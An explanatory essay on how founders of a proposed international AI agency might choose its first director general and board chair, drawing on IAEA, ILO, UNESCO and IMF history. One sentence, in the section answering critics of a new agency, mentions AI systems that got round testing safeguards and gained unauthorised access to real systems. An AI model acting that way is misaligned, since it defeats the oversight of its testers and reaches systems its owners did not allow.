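# Choosing the first director general and board chair of an international AI agency

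## What the two posts are, and which AI bodies would need them

States create international organisations by agreement and run them together. Most of these organisations have two leaders, whom outsiders easily confuse. The director general is the chief executive, a full-time official who heads the staff, draws up the budget and speaks for the organisation in public. The board chair presides over the meetings at which member states decide what the organisation will do. The chair is usually a diplomat or official of a member state and keeps working for that state while serving as chair.

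In 2026, academics, AI companies and about twenty governments called for a new international body to deal with the risks of AI. If they get one, its founders will have to appoint a director general and a board chair before it has rules, staff or a track record.

### Who appoints whom

Authority in such a body comes from its member states. In a large organisation, they all meet in a full conference, perhaps once a year. The conference is too large and meets too rarely to run the organisation, so a smaller governing board of member states directs the work between conferences. An organisation with few members can do without the conference and seat every member on the board.

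The board normally picks the director general, though in some organisations the conference must approve the choice. The director general hires and directs the permanent staff, called the secretariat, who are not supposed to take orders from their own governments. The board elects its chair from among its members, often for a much shorter term than the director general's.

The director general and the chair both answer to the board. The director general reports to it and depends on it for money and reappointment. The chair is a colleague of the other members, who can decline to re-elect them, and represents a government that can recall them at any time. The chair gives no orders to the staff, but controls the agenda and the private consultations that come before a decision. Those decisions include the choice of a director general, so the chair runs much of the process that fills that post.

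### The two agencies that AI proposals resemble

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Nearly every state belongs to it, and its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that governments are not turning civilian material into weapons. Its director general can become a prominent political figure. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat in the post, was running for secretary-general of the United Nations in August 2026 (Idiart, 2026, *Rafael Grossi*). Much of the agency's appeal to people who worry about AI comes from its history. It policed civilian nuclear energy even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so bitter rivals evidently can accept the same inspector. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, and that it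 would have to respond rapidly to changing circumstances (Outlook India, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). Responding rapidly may be hard for a body with almost every state as a member.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is a group of oil-consuming countries that runs its own affairs within the framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. According to the IEA's *Structure*, the agency has no separate conference, and every member sits on the Governing Board through its energy minister or a senior stand-in. Ministers meet every two years to set the broad direction, and officials meet at least once a quarter to take the working decisions, which bind the members in international law. A chair and three vice-chairs form the board's bureau. The board appoints the chief executive, called the executive director, every four years. It decides procedure, recommendations and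 the management of the work programme by a majority of weighted votes. Everything else, including the use of the agency's emergency measures, requires unanimity, though in practice the board decides most matters by consensus.

Parts of the IEA's model suit AI rather well. Companies have no vote at the IEA, but they advise it through standing boards for oil, coal, renewables and other industries. A designer of an AI agency will want something similar, since companies have the models and most of the people who understand them. An agency like the IEA can also start with a few members and work with other countries as associates. The AI proposals for a forum of leading states look more like the IEA than the IAEA, whether or not their backers intend the resemblance.

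### Why a first appointment is not a succession

If the IEA's board could not agree on its next executive director, the dispute would be embarrassing, but the agency would survive it. The board could ask the sitting director to stay on for a few months, and the staff would keep publishing oil statistics. Every member would know how many votes it held and how many a candidate needed.

A new agency has no incumbent to stay in the post while members argue over whom to appoint. It also has no predecessor to compare candidates with and little settled idea of what the job involves, so the first director general will partly define the post by doing it. But the lack of an incumbent also helps the founders, who have no entrenched office-holder to remove and can write the job description freely.

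The missing rules cause a worse problem. In a succession, the voting rule is set before the candidates are known, but at a founding, governments may have to choose the rule when they can already guess who will stand. A state whose candidate is broadly popular will then argue for a simple majority, and a state that fears that candidate will argue for unanimity. Everyone involved will know that these arguments about procedure are really about a person.

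The membership also keeps changing at a founding. A weighted majority like the IEA's presupposes a fixed list of members, because each new member changes the total number of votes and therefore the number needed to win or to block. States that join early choose a leader whom later members must accept. Unlike in a succession, the choice of leader can also help to decide who the members are. A powerful government that is still undecided can make the appointment one of its conditions for joining, or it can stay away after seeing whom the early members chose.

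### The calls for an AI agency

The most developed recent proposal is for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, made in July 2026 by Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, who both worked on the UN's AI advisory body. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) argues that AI capabilities advance faster than governments can legislate or regulators can hire. It says that national rules are diverging while the companies and the harms cross borders, and that most states lack the capacity to regulate the most advanced ("frontier") models. Chesterman and Hall also argue that companies ask for trust but resist outside scrutiny, and that without deliberate effort the gains will go to the few countries that already have the computing power and the talent.

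The agency they describe would keep a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build up their own regulators, and give states a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, so its role is more modest than its name suggests. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and responsible companies could start it without waiting for a universal treaty. In their view, the United States and China are indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start.

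They also want the agency to be independent and globally representative, and the plan relies heavily on appointments for this. A coalition is not representative at first, so until more states join, the most visible sign that it intends to become so will be who leads the agency and where they come from.

OpenAI wants an international body too, though the kind it favours has changed over the year. In May it backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). It made its most ambitious proposal on 8 June, when Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. They said one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier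 development when needed". Their reason is that commercial and national competition is hard for any one party to escape. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

Nine days later, AI executives had lunch with the leaders at the G7 summit in France and discussed a standards forum, possibly led by the United States, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman publicly argued for a US-led forum in a July newspaper article, which Chesterman and Hall criticised for leaving out the UN. By September, OpenAI's head of global affairs was writing about "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need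 to act*, treats credible American standards as the condition for leading abroad.

These positions are consistent with one another, but they require different people. Compatible national standards need no new agency and so no director general. A forum could manage with a rotating chair and a few staff. An organisation that can slow down the world's leading laboratories needs someone to bring the evidence that it is time to do so, and someone to get rival governments to act on that evidence within weeks. The first task looks like a director general's and the second like a chair's. Altman and Pachocki do not say who would do either.

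On 21 September the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a short statement by national leaders. Its signatories asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". By the next day, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Of the states that Chesterman and Hall would like as early movers, Germany and Singapore had signed, but Britain, India and Japan had not. The United States and China had not signed either. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had his own plan to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20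 presidency.

At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The American government had taken a different approach in September, when President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

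The September statement names no leadership posts, and neither do the two news reports of Guterres's appeal, which is normal at such an early stage. Still, convening states when a model crosses a threshold implies an officer with the power to call the meeting, and another (or the same one) with the standing to declare that the model has crossed it. China's supporters are further along. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that 29 states signed an agreement in July to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kazakhstan signed both that agreement and the September statement.

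### The case for using the institutions that exist

Not everyone supports a new agency. In September 2023, Ryan Nabil, a technology policy analyst at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, told the UN's technology envoy that the UN should start AI initiatives inside its existing agencies and avoid creating a global one without a specific mandate (Nabil 2023, *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*).

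He argues, in part, that "AI risk" covers several unrelated problems. Autonomous weapons fall under arms control, facial recognition under human rights, and poor countries' access to AI under development policy. Each field already has its own institutions and disputes, and a single agency would have to mediate all of those disputes.

Nabil also thinks the nuclear comparison fails. Nuclear energy depends on reactors and fissile material, which inspectors can find and count, and on knowledge that governments keep secret. AI depends more on data, algorithms and skills, which spread easily. States dominate the nuclear sector, but private companies do most of the work in AI, so an agency that checks on governments would miss most of it. Above all, China, Russia and the United States broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad for them, and no comparable agreement exists about the long-term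 dangers of AI. In a revised version of the essay, he adds that when the UN took up its first resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023, India and Russia were among five states that voted against it and China was among eight that abstained, even though the text was non-binding and its subject narrow.

Chesterman and Hall's article works as a reply to much of this, although they do not address Nabil. He criticizes an agency without a specific mandate, while the one they propose has a fairly specific one. They accept that companies hold the technology but draw the opposite conclusion, that all governments face the same private power, whatever their alignment, and so share an interest obscured by the picture of an East–West contest. They support the UN's existing bodies and call them a beginning.

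Events since 2023 have weakened some of Nabil's premises. He worried that long-term risks were too vague, but the September signatories could point to AI systems that had already got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. His point about low barriers to entry fits AI in general better than the frontier, where Lehane counts only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. Lehane also expects other models, including open ones, to approach today's frontier, so this answer to Nabil may not last. The objection about consensus has held up best. Chesterman and Hall get around it by starting without the states that disagree, which postpones the problem until those states are asked to accept a director general they didn't help choose.

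Nabil's route would avoid the founding appointments almost entirely, because AI work would go to bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, whose members chose their heads for other reasons. The UN's newer arrangements for AI also do without a chief executive. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, had two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Co-chairs are enough for a discussion, which doesn't require anyone to send inspectors afterwards.

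It is also unclear how much time founders would have. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis. If so, the states that create an AI agency will choose its first leaders in a hurry, from whichever candidates they already know and can all accept.

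## How much the first leader affects an organisation's credibility

A new organisation has no record, so governments and the press tend to judge it by the person in charge. There is less evidence than one might expect, however, that the first leader determines whether it succeeds or fails. The leader's effect on credibility is hard to assess partly because "credibility" can mean three things, and an appointment can improve one of them while damaging another.

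A government may call an organisation credible because it seems impartial, and so likely to report on the government's friends and rivals alike, or because it seems competent, and so usually right. It may also mean that powerful states will back the organisation when somebody defies it. An organisation can have one of these qualities without the others. If an AI agency employed superb scientists from neutral countries but Washington and Beijing both ignored their reports, members could trust the reports and still have no way of slowing down a laboratory.

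### What an appointment can change

Nationality matters most for impartiality, because governments suspect, with some reason, that a director general will favour their home country. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's professional staff in an agency grew about four percentage points a year faster when one of its nationals was head or deputy head, or about four extra people after a year for a country that started with 100. Support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, showed no such effect. The countries' staff numbers were not already growing faster before the appointment, so the appointment probably caused much of the growth. Rival governments are unlikely to care whether favouritism is the reason, but it need not be. Home governments also gave these agencies more money, and donors often get to supply people for the programmes they fund.

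*Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, reports that under a UN General Assembly rule no one should normally succeed a compatriot in a senior UN post, though several departments have not followed this since 2007. The rule doesn't apply to a first appointment because there is no predecessor.

Founders might instead look for someone from a small, inoffensive country. The Nordic countries have done well at the UN, but this may owe as much to diplomatic effort as to trust. From 1950 to 2007, Swedes held on average 4.3% of the 80 or so most senior Secretariat posts, while Sweden had about 0.1% of the world's population. The best predictor of which countries get these posts is the number of embassies they run, and measures of neutrality do not predict it.

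Competence seems easier to judge, because anyone can examine a candidate's career. A respected scientist or regulator can get people to take an agency's early reports seriously before it has a track record, and can persuade good people to leave secure jobs to work there. However, members do not always want an expert. *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy* (Arias, Carnegie and Clark, 2026) argues that populist leaders prefer political appointees to experts, partly to signal hostility to elites and partly to control organisations they distrust. Other members can infer from such an appointment how much independence to expect.

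Of the three, backing from powerful states is the hardest to gain through an appointment. A director general who is close to a powerful government can get its attention, but the agency may lose its reputation for impartiality elsewhere. It is also hard to tell whether an appointment causes a state's backing. Powerful countries are better at securing the top posts, according to *Mediating power?*, which covers the heads of 69 organisations from 1970 to 2017. So when a strong state supports an organisation led by its own national, the support may well have come before the appointment.

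Broad support for a candidate does not guarantee that a major member will stay. In October 2025, UNESCO's board chose Khaled El-Enany of Egypt as the next head with 55 votes to his only rival's two. The United States did not vote. Al-Monitor's *UN cultural agency selects Egypt's El-Enany new chief* (2025) reported that it had already decided to leave at the end of 2026, taking about 8% of the budget with it. El-Enany's near-unanimous support on the board did not change that decision.

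### What the research can separate

The classic claim comes from the political scientist Robert Cox, who wrote in 1969 that the quality of the executive head "may prove to be the most critical single determinant" of how far international organisations grow in scope and authority. Later writers sometimes leave out the "may", though Mikkelsen keeps it in a 2022 doctoral thesis on executive heads. Cox was also writing about growth rather than credibility, and an organisation can take on new work without becoming more trusted.

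Nearly fifty years later, Hall and Woods (2018), in *Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations*, still described their work as a starting point. They found a leader's effect hard to measure because it is hard to attribute an outcome to one person, and because executive heads differ greatly in their powers and circumstances. They sorted the limits on a head into legal-political, resource and bureaucratic constraints. These constraints probably differ in strength when an agency is founded. A new agency has no entrenched staff to resist the director general, but it may have very little money, and members can still rewrite the rules if they dislike what the director general does.

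Kennard and Stanescu (2020) argue in *Do International Bureaucrats Matter?* that officials have an independent effect on policy only where the organisation's institutions make the delegation of power to them credible. If members can easily interfere, it matters much less whom they appoint.

The most detailed test of whether leaders change policy concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions to the loans. Some conditions concern labour, such as cutting public wages or making it easier to dismiss workers. In *Partisan Technocrats*, Copelovitch and Rickard (2021) asked whether the IMF demands fewer labour conditions when its chief executive, the managing director, comes from the left. They scored each managing director by the share of left-wing economic positions in their party's last manifesto before the director joined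 the IMF. Using data on up to 197 loan programmes in 63 countries from 1983 to 2012, they compared loans to the same country under different managing directors. They adjusted for economic conditions, how closely the borrower voted at the UN with the IMF's big shareholders, and trends over time.

IMF loans tended to carry fewer labour conditions under more left-leaning managing directors. In Copelovitch and Rickard's model, moving from Christine Lagarde's score of 7.23 to Michel Camdessus's 13.04, where higher is more left-leaning, lowers the predicted number of conditions from 4.01 to 2.48.

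Those two figures look wrong. The average programme in the sample had 1.04 labour conditions. The drop of 1.53 also equals the difference in scores (5.81) multiplied by the model's coefficient (0.263), and in this type of model that product is a change in the logarithm of the expected number of conditions. Copelovitch and Rickard seem to have reported logarithms as counts. On the correct scale, the model implies a fall of nearly four-fifths, which is a large effect to attribute to one person's politics.

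A bigger problem is that the sample contains many loans but only six managing directors. The ideology score changes only when the managing director does, so anything else that changed at about the same time could produce the pattern. For example, Greece's 2010 loan, under the socialist Dominique Strauss-Kahn, had four labour conditions, and its 2012 loan, under the conservative Lagarde, had eleven. But Greece was also two years further into a crisis by then, which could explain the increase. The scoring is a bit strange too, because it places Rodrigo de Rato, a Spanish conservative, further left than two French socialists.

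Because states choose the managing director, the choice may simply reflect what the big shareholders already want. To address this, Copelovitch and Rickard first predicted each managing director's ideology from other facts, including the politics of the five largest shareholders, whether the previous managing director was French, and the number of banking crises worldwide. They then used only the predicted part to explain loan conditions, and the result held. This method works only if those facts affect loan conditions solely through the choice of managing director, which is hard to believe of banking crises or the shareholders' politics. Copelovitch and Rickard themselves call the findings suggestive and do not claim to have proved causation.

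Their explanation of how an IMF managing director could matter is more useful to founders. The managing director steers the board's discussions, joins in private crisis talks and promotes like-minded staff. Strauss-Kahn, for example, brought in Olivier Blanchard, who shared his views on government spending, as chief economist. But the managing director also chairs the IMF's Executive Board, so an AI agency that gave the two posts to different people should expect each to have less influence.

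Studying officials below the top post gives a larger sample. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang et al., 2024) examined IMF mission chiefs, the staff members with primary responsibility for a particular country. There were 835 of them, according to PoliSciData's *How IMF Mission Chiefs' Biases Shape Lending Conditions*, and their ideological leanings also affected the policies that the IMF imposed. Because hundreds of these officials served under the same managing directors, it is much easier to separate a person's influence from that of the times. The result suggests that individuals matter, but also that the first director general may matter mainly through the first hundred people they hire.

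None of this work measures credibility directly. Steinberg and McDowell (2024) come closer in *Race, Representation, and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*. They counted only four Black leaders among 145 heads of 25 major organisations, though several more have reached top posts since 2017. They ran seven survey experiments in South Africa and the United States and three in Kenya, designed to separate the effect of a leader's race from that of the leader's home region. They expected a Black leader to make an organisation more legitimate in the eyes of Black respondents, with a weaker or even negative effect among white ones, and found that Black leadership does enhance legitimacy. The experimental design rules out the explanation that the organisation was already gaining legitimacy. But the subjects were members of the public reading about a leader, and a foreign ministry deciding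 whether to let inspectors in has other things to consider.

First leaders are harder still to study. *Glass Ceilings, Glass Walls, and Glass Cliffs* has the largest dataset on executive heads, covering 2,030 people in 400 organisations, but each organisation has only one first head, and nobody can rerun its founding with someone else. States may also pick strong leaders for organisations they already mean to support, so that support could explain both the choice of leader and the organisation's success. Writers can also choose first leaders to suit an argument. A list that starts with Albert Thomas of the International Labour Organization gives a very different impression from one that starts with Sterling Cole, who left the IAEA after a single term, José Bustani, whom members voted out of the chemical weapons organisation, or Hélène Pelosse, who quit as interim head of the renewable energy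 agency within two years.

### Albert Thomas at the International Labour Organization

Albert Thomas, the first director of the International Labour Organization (ILO), is the best case for the view that an organisation's success can depend on its founder. The Versailles peace treaty had created the ILO on paper, and its first conference met in Washington in the autumn of 1919. The ILO's Governing Body, which included governments, employers and workers, had to choose a director to lead the permanent staff.

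Bramsnaes, a member of the Danish delegation, recalled the meetings in *The Election of Albert Thomas as the first Director of the ILO*. The favourite to become the ILO's first director was Harold Butler, a British civil servant who had helped to draft the treaty's labour chapter and had organised the conference. People also mentioned Arthur Fontaine, the head of the French delegation, and some delegates wanted to postpone the choice. Then the Governing Body made Fontaine its chair, provisionally at first, and confirmed him under pressure from the workers' group. That removed him as a candidate for director, perhaps against his wishes.

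The workers insisted on an immediate vote for director. In a secret ballot Thomas, a French socialist politician whom no government delegate had mentioned, beat Butler by nine votes to three, with several abstentions. Thomas won a second ballot by a smaller margin. Bramsnaes believed that most government members voted for Butler in that ballot, and that Thomas won because of the workers, with help from the employers. Mollenhauer, in *Thomas, Albert*, credits the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, and the French trade unions. It would be odd for Lloyd George's help to have been decisive if most government members voted for Butler, a British official. The Governing Body elected Thomas unanimously when it met in Paris in January 1920.

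So Thomas, the first director, took office with the workers' support, but most governments were unconvinced. Phelan was an Irish official who worked with him from January 1920 until Thomas's death and later led the ILO himself. In *Recalling Albert Thomas*, he wrote that there was no model for an office staffed by people of many nationalities, and that Thomas had to invent one. According to Phelan, Thomas also protected his staff from pressure by their own governments. He travelled constantly, and studied each country's politics and industry before he arrived so that he could show ministers how the ILO's work related to their own problems.

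Thomas also enlarged the job. By Phelan's account, the early Governing Body neither acted as a body nor governed anything. Thomas imposed decisions on it from the start, while trying to turn it into a board that could stand up to him. He also got the annual conference to look at social problems as a whole, though many delegates would have kept to the technical agenda.

Thomas probably did most for the ILO's credibility by opposing his own country in court. The French government maintained that the ILO had no authority over agricultural work. Thomas argued against France at the international court in The Hague and won, and France accepted the decision. This was better evidence of his impartiality than a promise would have been, because he took some personal risk to oppose the government most likely to expect favours from him, on a question that mattered to it.

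Phelan and Bramsnaes both credited Thomas with nearly all of the ILO's success, but both admired him, and Phelan was speaking only two years after his death. The ILO already had a treaty behind it when Thomas took over, and the Washington conference had adopted several labour conventions almost unanimously, though Phelan dismissed that success as the last surge of a brief post-war mood. The ILO also benefited from the work of Butler, the other candidate for director, who stayed on as deputy and ran much of the administration.

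The ILO carried on under Butler after Thomas died in 1932, which offers a rough check on how much its credibility depended on its first director. The United States had hosted the founding conference without joining, and Thomas had not secured its membership in twelve years, despite political missions to America. It joined in 1934, two years after Butler took over, but Franklin Roosevelt's election surely explains that better than any difference between the two men. Thomas could make the ILO look impartial and competent, but the backing of the world's largest economy depended on American politics.

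### Julian Huxley at UNESCO

A conference in London agreed the constitution of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, in November 1945. A few weeks later, in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (Benton)*, Benton told the American secretary of state that the United States could, by general understanding, nominate the permanent head if it wished. "The choice of this man is crucial," he wrote. He thought UNESCO needed both money and good leaders, and that the leaders perhaps mattered more because good ones would make sure the money came. He did not want to press for an American unless the government could find one of real stature.

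By the time of UNESCO's first General Conference, in Paris in late 1946, the United States had a candidate, Francis Biddle, a former attorney general who had been a judge at Nuremberg. The Executive Board, which had to nominate someone for the conference to approve, took nearly a fortnight and about two dozen secret sessions to choose Julian Huxley, the British biologist who had been running the preparatory commission. A note in *Mills to Evatt and Dedman* records that the Australian government had told its delegation to support him. The conference approved Huxley by 22 votes to three, with two blank papers, and the United States announced that it had voted in favour.

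Huxley then disclosed that he had promised to leave after two years of a six-year term. Time's *World Brains Truster* reported that "observers scented a compromise". Officially, the shorter term was Huxley's own request, made in a letter before the vote. There is a fair amount of circumstantial evidence for a bargain. The Americans had wanted someone else but accepted Huxley, who then appointed an American, Walter Laves of the US Bureau of the Budget, as his deputy. Maurel (2011), drawing on American diplomatic archives, concludes that the US was interested in UNESCO for political and economic reasons, which would explain why Washington wanted a senior American there.

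Huxley's eminence did not settle doubts about the organisation. Time reported that some delegates disliked his atheism and his support for birth control, eugenics and state planning. Several small countries regretted that national prestige had played any part in the choice. Mills reported wide support for a smaller budget than the one proposed by the commission Huxley had been running, and New Zealand's delegates thought the programme needed drastic cuts. The American delegate also argued for a smaller budget, saying that small states might otherwise be unable to afford membership. The United States thus voted for Huxley but against his budget at the same conference, which fits poorly with Benton's theory.

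According to Time, another reason most delegates chose Huxley was that they hoped he would bring in the Soviet Union, without which they expected UNESCO to fail. The Soviet Union did not join until 1954, long after he had left.

It is also hard to say how much Huxley changed UNESCO's work. He and Joseph Needham, the first head of its natural science section, strongly influenced its approach to science. But according to the report enclosed with Benton's memorandum, every delegation in London had already supported adding science to UNESCO's name and purposes. Huxley influenced how UNESCO would pursue that shared aim.

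The short term at least let members choose again after seeing the organisation at work. In 1948 they elected Jaime Torres Bodet of Mexico for a full term by 38 votes to two, after many delegations had publicly backed him.

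## How the IAEA chooses its director general and board chair

The IAEA's members had four difficult years under their first director general, whom the Soviet Union had not wanted, before they could choose another. They have chosen six so far. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, has one sentence on how to choose a director general. The voting threshold comes from the Board of Governors' rules of procedure, and most of the rest is custom.

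### Sterling Cole, 1957

An annex to the Statute created a preparatory commission of 18 states, which worked from October 1956 until the first General Conference a year later. It drafted a budget, a programme and rules, and named 13 members of the first Board. The big powers discussed the choice of director general directly with each other, and finding one was not among the commission's main tasks.

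Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and worked for the agency until the early 1980s, recalls in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that many delegations expected the first director general to be a scientist from a neutral country. They most often mentioned Harry Brynielsson, who ran Sweden's atomic energy company. In August 1957, however, The New York Times reported that the United States would propose Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman from upstate New York. The United States had formally raised Cole's name with the Soviet representative, Vassily Emelyanov, in June, and the two governments had bargained over which posts the Soviet Union would get in return.

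Cole was a lawyer who had once taught in public schools, according to the IAEA's *In Memoriam*. He knew little nuclear science, but he chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had to approve American participation in the agency. Few others could have reassured Congress as much as director general. The United States was in effect giving up a leader who looked impartial and expert for one who might keep the United States, the most important member, in the agency.

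At the first General Conference, in October 1957, the Soviet delegation said for the record that it preferred a neutral director general, but it did not insist on a vote. By then the Board had elected Pavel Winkler of Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, as its first chair. Fischer writes that this "appears" to have been in return for Soviet agreement to Cole's appointment. That is weak evidence of a deal, though a deal would fit with the bargaining in June. If there was one, it favored the Americans, because a chair serves for one year and a director general for four.

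The founders also ran into a problem that nobody had foreseen. Only the Board could propose a director general, but the Board was incomplete until the conference elected the rest of its members, and the conference could not approve an appointment that the Board had not yet made. The founders therefore held a brief regular session of the conference to elect them. The Board then met and made its decisions, and the conference reconvened in a special session to approve them. An AI agency with both a board and a conference would face the same problem when it started unless its treaty dealt with it.

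The IAEA's *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Board of Governors* (1957), which the Board issued that month, already required a two-thirds majority to appoint the director general. Governments had known since August that the Americans wanted Cole, so they were settling the threshold and the candidate at almost the same time. But there is no sign that anyone wrote the rule to suit him, and the commission's staff had based much of their drafting on UN precedents.

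Cole's term went badly. Ralph Bunche, who represented the UN at some of the agency's meetings, remarked that the Cold War raged more violently in the IAEA's Board than in the UN. The Board met 84 times in about its first nine months, and it took 25 meetings to decide whether to hire the first staff for the inspection division. The Board's rules already required Cole to report every two months on all major developments, and in June 1958 it insisted that he do so in writing, although there was still very little to report.

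One reason for the hostility, according to Fischer, was the American decision to impose a compatriot. Another was Cole's manner, since he was a blunt politician who spoke only English and had little patience with ambassadors. But the agency also had bad luck that Brynielsson would have faced too. The invasions of Hungary and Suez came just after states had agreed on the Statute, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik during the first conference, and a crisis over Berlin followed.

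A stronger objection to choosing Cole is that the choice did not achieve its purpose, because he had less influence in Washington than the Americans had presumably hoped. The United States went on to supply nuclear materials to its friends through bilateral agreements, bypassing the agency. In 1958 it accepted inspections by Euratom, the European nuclear body, as a substitute for the IAEA's. Cole, who was less dependent on Washington than the Soviets had feared, objected to both policies and lost.

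### Sigvard Eklund, 1961

When Cole's term ran out, he had few supporters left. The Soviet Union would not support an American, the new Kennedy administration had no reason to help a Republican, and the western Europeans disliked him. The Swiss diplomat Paul Jolles, who had run the preparatory commission's staff and then much of the agency, might have been acceptable to everyone, but he had already taken a senior job with his own government.

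So the United States went back to the 1957 plan and backed a neutral scientist, Sigvard Eklund of Sweden. Eklund had been secretary-general of a large UN conference on atomic energy in 1958, and European nuclear officials thought highly of him. The Soviet Union had already accepted an American once and thought it was now a socialist's turn. It first proposed a three-person leadership under a Bulgarian director general, then joined a group of African and Asian states in supporting Indonesia's ambassador.

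The Board chose Eklund, and the dispute continued in the General Conference, which approved him by 46 votes to 16, with five abstentions. Emelyanov walked out. He said that Moscow would not deal with Eklund, and that he himself would refuse to talk to Eklund and ignore anything Eklund wrote to him.

The boycott did not last. The Soviet Union came to value Eklund highly, supported his reappointment four times, and might have backed him again in 1981 if he had not retired after twenty years. Fischer, who worked under Eklund and clearly admired him, gives him much of the credit for calming the Board. Eklund consulted governments before meetings so that they could avoid votes, and the Board eventually met only a few times a year. But the decisive change came in 1963, when the Soviet Union decided it wanted international inspections after all. From then on, the two superpowers largely agreed about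 what the agency was for.

These outcomes would have been hard to predict from the two votes. Cole took office with no formal votes against him at the conference, but the Board fought him for four years. Eklund began with 16 votes against him and a Soviet walkout. A founding government whose candidate is approved quietly should not assume that the objectors have been won over. A government that loses openly may still accept the outcome later if the agency proves useful to it.

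### The dispute that produced the 1991 procedure

For more than thirty years the Board had no written procedure for finding candidates. The first three directors general came from the United States or Sweden. After Eklund retired, the Board chose another Swede, Hans Blix, who was still in office when developing countries pressed the Board to change how it found candidates.

In 1990 the Philippines asked the General Conference to limit directors general to two consecutive terms and to have the Board write proper rules for appointing them. The conference adopted a softer text presented by the Group of 77, which represents developing countries. In it, the conference asked the Board to adopt "appropriate policy and procedures". The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) records the argument that followed in the Board.

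The Philippine governor, Laviña, complained that the agency had never announced a vacancy. He said the post should rotate among regions, as similar posts did elsewhere in the UN system, and that three conference resolutions since 1981 had already asked the Board to give particular consideration to candidates from developing countries. He saw the Board's composition as the underlying problem. The General Conference elects most of the Board's members, and the Board designates the rest as the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Laviña said these designated members were permanent in practice and could block any major decision they disliked.

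Most of the others wanted to stay free to choose case by case. Poland argued that the Statute made competence and integrity the main consideration, and saw no reason why a director general should not serve several terms. France refused any limit on terms. Nigeria, which hoped for a director general from the developing world, also thought rigid regulations undesirable, so the objections did not come only from rich countries or their allies. Cameroon would have liked a working group to study the question but recognized there was no consensus for one.

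The Board's chair consulted the governors privately and found that few wanted a policy on who should get the job, but many would accept a clearer timetable. He drafted one, and the Board adopted it on 14 June 1991 as a "sequence of steps". It included the vacancy notice Laviña had wanted, but not rotation or a term limit.

Every director general chosen since then has come from a country that had not held the post before: Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt, Yukiya Amano of Japan and Rafael Grossi of Argentina. The open call for nominations may explain this, but three appointments are limited evidence, and the complaints of 1990 may have changed what governments thought others would accept, whatever the procedure.

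### The procedure today

Under Article VII.A of the Statute, the Board appoints the director general for four years with the approval of the General Conference. The 1991 procedure begins in September of the year before the appointment, when the Board chair writes to tell all member states that the term is ending, that the Board intends to appoint someone the following June, and that nominations are due by a set date. The chair also tells them whether the sitting director general is available for another term. If so, he or she automatically becomes a candidate.

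Governments nominate the candidates, who need not be their own citizens, so nobody can apply directly. The chair sends the names and CVs to the Board and, soon after the closing date, starts consulting informally to find out whether one candidate is acceptable to everyone. If so, the chair proposes that person, and the Board can appoint them without a ballot.

The 1991 steps did not include a balloting method for when members disagree. The Board was supposed to agree on one when the time came, and it has tended to reuse what worked before. Rauf (2019), a former official who worked for two directors general, describes in *The IAEA* the method the Board adopted in August 2019, which followed the practice of 1997.

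During the consultations, the Board may hear the candidates in an open meeting. It may also hold straw polls, non-binding votes that show candidates how much support they have. Weak candidates can then withdraw before they lose a formal vote, and governments can look for a second choice.

If there is still no consensus, the Board votes by secret ballot in a closed meeting. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each round, and voting ends as soon as one candidate has two-thirds of the votes. Once only two candidates remain, the Board holds up to three more rounds between them.

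If neither has reached two-thirds by then, the members vote once more, and whoever gets a simple majority becomes the "leading candidate". Each member then votes yes or no on that person alone, or abstains. If the leading candidate fails to get two-thirds, the members vote on the other candidate in the same way. If both fail, the Board discards the whole list and the chair calls for new nominations, in which the losing candidates may stand again.

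A candidate who passes at any stage goes to an open meeting of the Board, which normally appoints them by acclamation, without a vote. Members can ask for a secret ballot instead, in which the candidate would again need a two-thirds majority. Acclamation lets governments that opposed the winner join in the appointment without explaining how they voted.

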